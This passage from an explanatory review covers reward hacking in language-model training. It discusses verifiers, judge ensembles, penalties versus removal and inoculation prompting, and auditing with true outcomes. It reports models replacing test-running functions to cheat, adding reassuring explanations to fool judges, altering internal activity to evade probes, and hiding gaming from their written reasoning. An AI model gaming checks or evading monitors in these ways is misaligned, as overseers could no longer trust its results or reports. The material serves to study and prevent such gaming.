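Filtered fine-tuning can work with a strict filter, as the programming experiments showed, so improvements to the scorer should focus on accepting fewer bad outputs. Training a better scorer is difficult because a model often can't see the flaw in its own plausible solution. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) found that the same model can often find the flaw when it has a correct solution to compare with.

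The method uses two copies of a verifier, a model that accepts or rejects a solution and gives feedback explaining why. Only the teacher copy is given a reference solution. The student copy generates verdicts and feedback, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. An additional reinforcement learning term rewards correct verdicts. After training, the student works without references.

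Wu and Raghunathan compared a trained verifier with an untrained one on hard mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B revised its solutions for up to 20 rounds in response to the verifier. When the two verifiers had accepted the same share of solutions, the trained one's precision was three to five times as high. With the untrained verifier, scores kept rising but accuracy did not change. On the easier of two groups of problems, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. Simply fine-tuning the student on the teacher's written feedback gave no improvement.

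The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the solutions. After ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping, the model's first-attempt accuracy on the easier group rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. But the reward still came from the known answers, and the verifier's output served only as advice. The experiment therefore doesn't show how reliable the verifier would be if its verdicts determined what the model learned from.

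The method also needs reference solutions, which conversations rarely have. A judge of shopping advice could perhaps learn from a copy of itself that sees the full table of products, but Wu and Raghunathan tested the method only on mathematics and science.

Several judges can also catch more errors than one if their mistakes differ. Suppose each judge accepts 10% of bad outputs and an output needs approval from all three. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of bad outputs get through. If half of each judge's mistakes are shared by all three, just over 5% get through, and repeated training will favour those outputs. Requiring all three approvals also rejects more good outputs. If each judge independently rejects 10% of good outputs, 27% are rejected overall. Khalaf and colleagues report that combining reward models has had varying success against gaming, and it requires more computation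 for scoring.

Another approach is to repair the scorer during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a reinforcement learning method in which a language model regularly reads the outputs and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies the penalties to every output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the evolving penalties, training could continue for longer and ended with better results, including in conversations of several turns. Updating the penalties addresses the problem that a judge's errors change as the model improves. However, the method can only help with habits that the reviewing model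 recognises as bad, and the judge has to read every output again.

Testing with a separate judge, like testing on an unfamiliar simulator, can reveal gaming but doesn't prevent it. The test judge should use a different model and different instructions from the judge used in training. If developers start using the test judge's scores to choose between versions, it becomes part of the selection process and is less likely to reveal gaming.

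### Penalise, remove or inoculate?

In the programming task that Wong and colleagues used, the model earns 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for passing the tests. It can also cheat by replacing the function that runs the tests. Earlier reinforcement learning experiments on this task compared several responses to cheating, with three training runs for each set-up.

A penalty lowers the score of outputs that a monitor flags, while removal leaves those outputs out of the training update. Inoculation prompting, which needs no monitor, adds an instruction during training that asks the model to exploit the loophole or to care only about passing the tests. Developers drop the instruction after training and hope that the model will connect cheating with the instruction instead of learning to cheat by default.

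With no safeguard, the trained model cheated on 79% of test problems. With a perfect monitor, the rate was about 0% when cheats were penalised and 0.9% when they were removed from training. Both models solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. But even with every successful cheat removed, the model trained with removal increasingly replaced the test function even when its solution was right, because those outputs stayed in training.

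Across all monitors, perfect and imperfect, cheating rose above 20% in four of 15 runs with removal and one of 15 with penalties. Chance could easily produce that difference. Runs with the same safeguard varied widely, and most ended with either almost no cheating or 40% to 60% cheating. Removal preserved programming ability slightly better, by 2.3 percentage points at the same monitor accuracy, probably because wrongly penalising answers trains the model to avoid good code.

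Inoculation prompting gave modest and unreliable protection. Some models rarely cheated once the inoculation instruction was removed, while others had learned the habit almost completely, and the most protective prompt also reduced performance the most. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found a similar pattern in a reinforcement learning test on code, where inoculated models cheated at average rates of 23% to 45%, depending on the test prompt, with a spread of 10 to 17 points around each average. The technique has looked more effective in other uses. Anthropic researchers found that it reduced the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning to cheat, and other researchers used it to reduce cheating in supervised fine-tuning, though the results varied with the prompt.

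Wong and colleagues later ran each set-up ten times and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. Imperfect monitors did much worse. Most runs with a straightforward penalty still ended in cheating, whether the monitor was a judge model or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In the earlier experiments, penalties based on a probe had prevented cheating in all three runs. That probe had learned from examples of loopholes in the same task, while the later one learned from other datasets, so the longer training and extra runs may not fully explain the change.

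Whether cheating pays depends on how often the model can solve the problem. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time and the penalty is 3 points. An uncaught cheat earns 3.5 points and a caught one 0.5, for an average of 0.8. If the model solves a share *s* of problems honestly, and the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of its honest attempts, the average for an honest attempt is:

s × 3.2 + (1 − s) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 3 × s

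At the 35% success rate that Wong and colleagues give, answering honestly earns 1.25 points, which is more than cheating earns. Below a 20% success rate, cheating earns more, even though the monitor catches nine cheats in ten. This fits their finding that adding easier problems reduced cheating, with or without a monitor. A larger penalty would also reduce cheating, but it would do more harm to honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake.

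A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how useful it was. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, probably because their errors were random and the model couldn't learn to exploit them. When a judge penalised the model, more of the model's cheats came with explanations and reassuring details that made them look innocent. These features were only weakly correlated with the judge's errors, so they probably explain a small part of the evasion. Models trained against a probe first used cheats that the probe already missed, and later changed their internal activity so that it worked less well.

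With stronger or more frequent penalties, models cheated less but also learned more evasion. Wong and colleagues used these findings to redesign the monitors for two other tasks, medical chat and short biographies. In some versions, the rate of agreeing with patients' wrong guesses or inventing facts fell back to its level before training.

Training that puts pressure on a model's written reasoning can hide gaming without reducing it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, terms related to gaming became 61% less frequent, while signs of gaming in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of gaming that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

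### Leaving flagged outputs out of fine-tuning

These experiments used reinforcement learning on code, and the safeguards affect filtered fine-tuning differently. Leaving out flagged outputs resembles removal, since training does not push the model away from the cheats. Stopping after a few rounds also reduces the pressure to evade the monitor. But the missed cheats still enter the training set, and their share grows as honest successes become rarer. If 20% of outputs are cheats and the monitor misses a tenth of them, the missed cheats make up 17% of the training set when the model solves 10% of problems honestly, and 67% when it solves 1%.

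If every cheat has the same small chance of escaping the monitor, cheats become rarer in later rounds, but a kind of cheat that the monitor always misses will persist, like the hidden errors in the worked example. Filtering can also leave milder versions of the same fault, which is how it backfired in the chatbot experiments by Williams and colleagues.

Even a few missed cheats can matter if reinforcement learning follows. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and let them alter the program that checks the answer. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check, about 1.2% of which were cheats. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the solutions they had kept, which is filtered imitation, not self-training.

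Immediately after fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated, so a test at that stage would have looked reassuring. Reinforcement learning then led some of them to cheat. Only two of eight models had learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, but after it several of the others began to do so within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 96%. Llama-3.1-8B and some smaller models cheated rarely or not at all.

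That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cheats, because fine-tuning also changed the models in other ways. In a more convincing test, Khalifa and colleagues kept the training set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. Models trained on the 5% set started cheating later than the others, and two of the three also ended with lower rates of cheating. Removing cheats from such a set requires checking accepted outputs against the true outcome at least once, which is easy for arithmetic but not for advice.

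### Auditing with true outcomes

Khalifa and colleagues could see the proxy reward rising as the true reward fell because they calculated the true reward separately and never trained on it. A developer can do the same on a smaller scale by setting aside some cases and comparing their real outcomes with their scores after every round. This could mean checking that a booking assistant's booking exists, or giving a tutor's students a new problem a week later.

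The size and makeup of an audit sample must depend on the fault auditors are looking for. If 1.2% of accepted outputs are cheats, a random audit of 100 outputs has a 30% chance of missing them all, while an audit of 250 has a 5% chance. If none of 300 randomly audited outputs is bad, the true rate is probably below 1%, but even a rate that low can include serious harm to a small group. When only 2% of users reward harmful advice, a random sample of 300 conversations will include about six with those users. Auditors can add conversations that have very high scores or on which two judges disagree, but they also need a random sample to estimate the overall rate.

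Audits lose their value if developers use them to make too many choices. Suppose developers audit 20 versions of a model on 200 cases each, and every version has a true success rate of 80%. The highest audit result will exceed that rate by about five points on average, purely by chance. Similarly, the true scores used to choose HedgeTune's number of candidates can't also show that the choice works. A final audit needs cases that played no part in any earlier decision.

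An audit reduces gaming only if someone acts on it, by stopping training, returning to an earlier version of the model or correcting the scorer. The audited cases can help correct the scorer because they show where it went wrong, but using them this way makes them part of training, so the next audit needs new cases.
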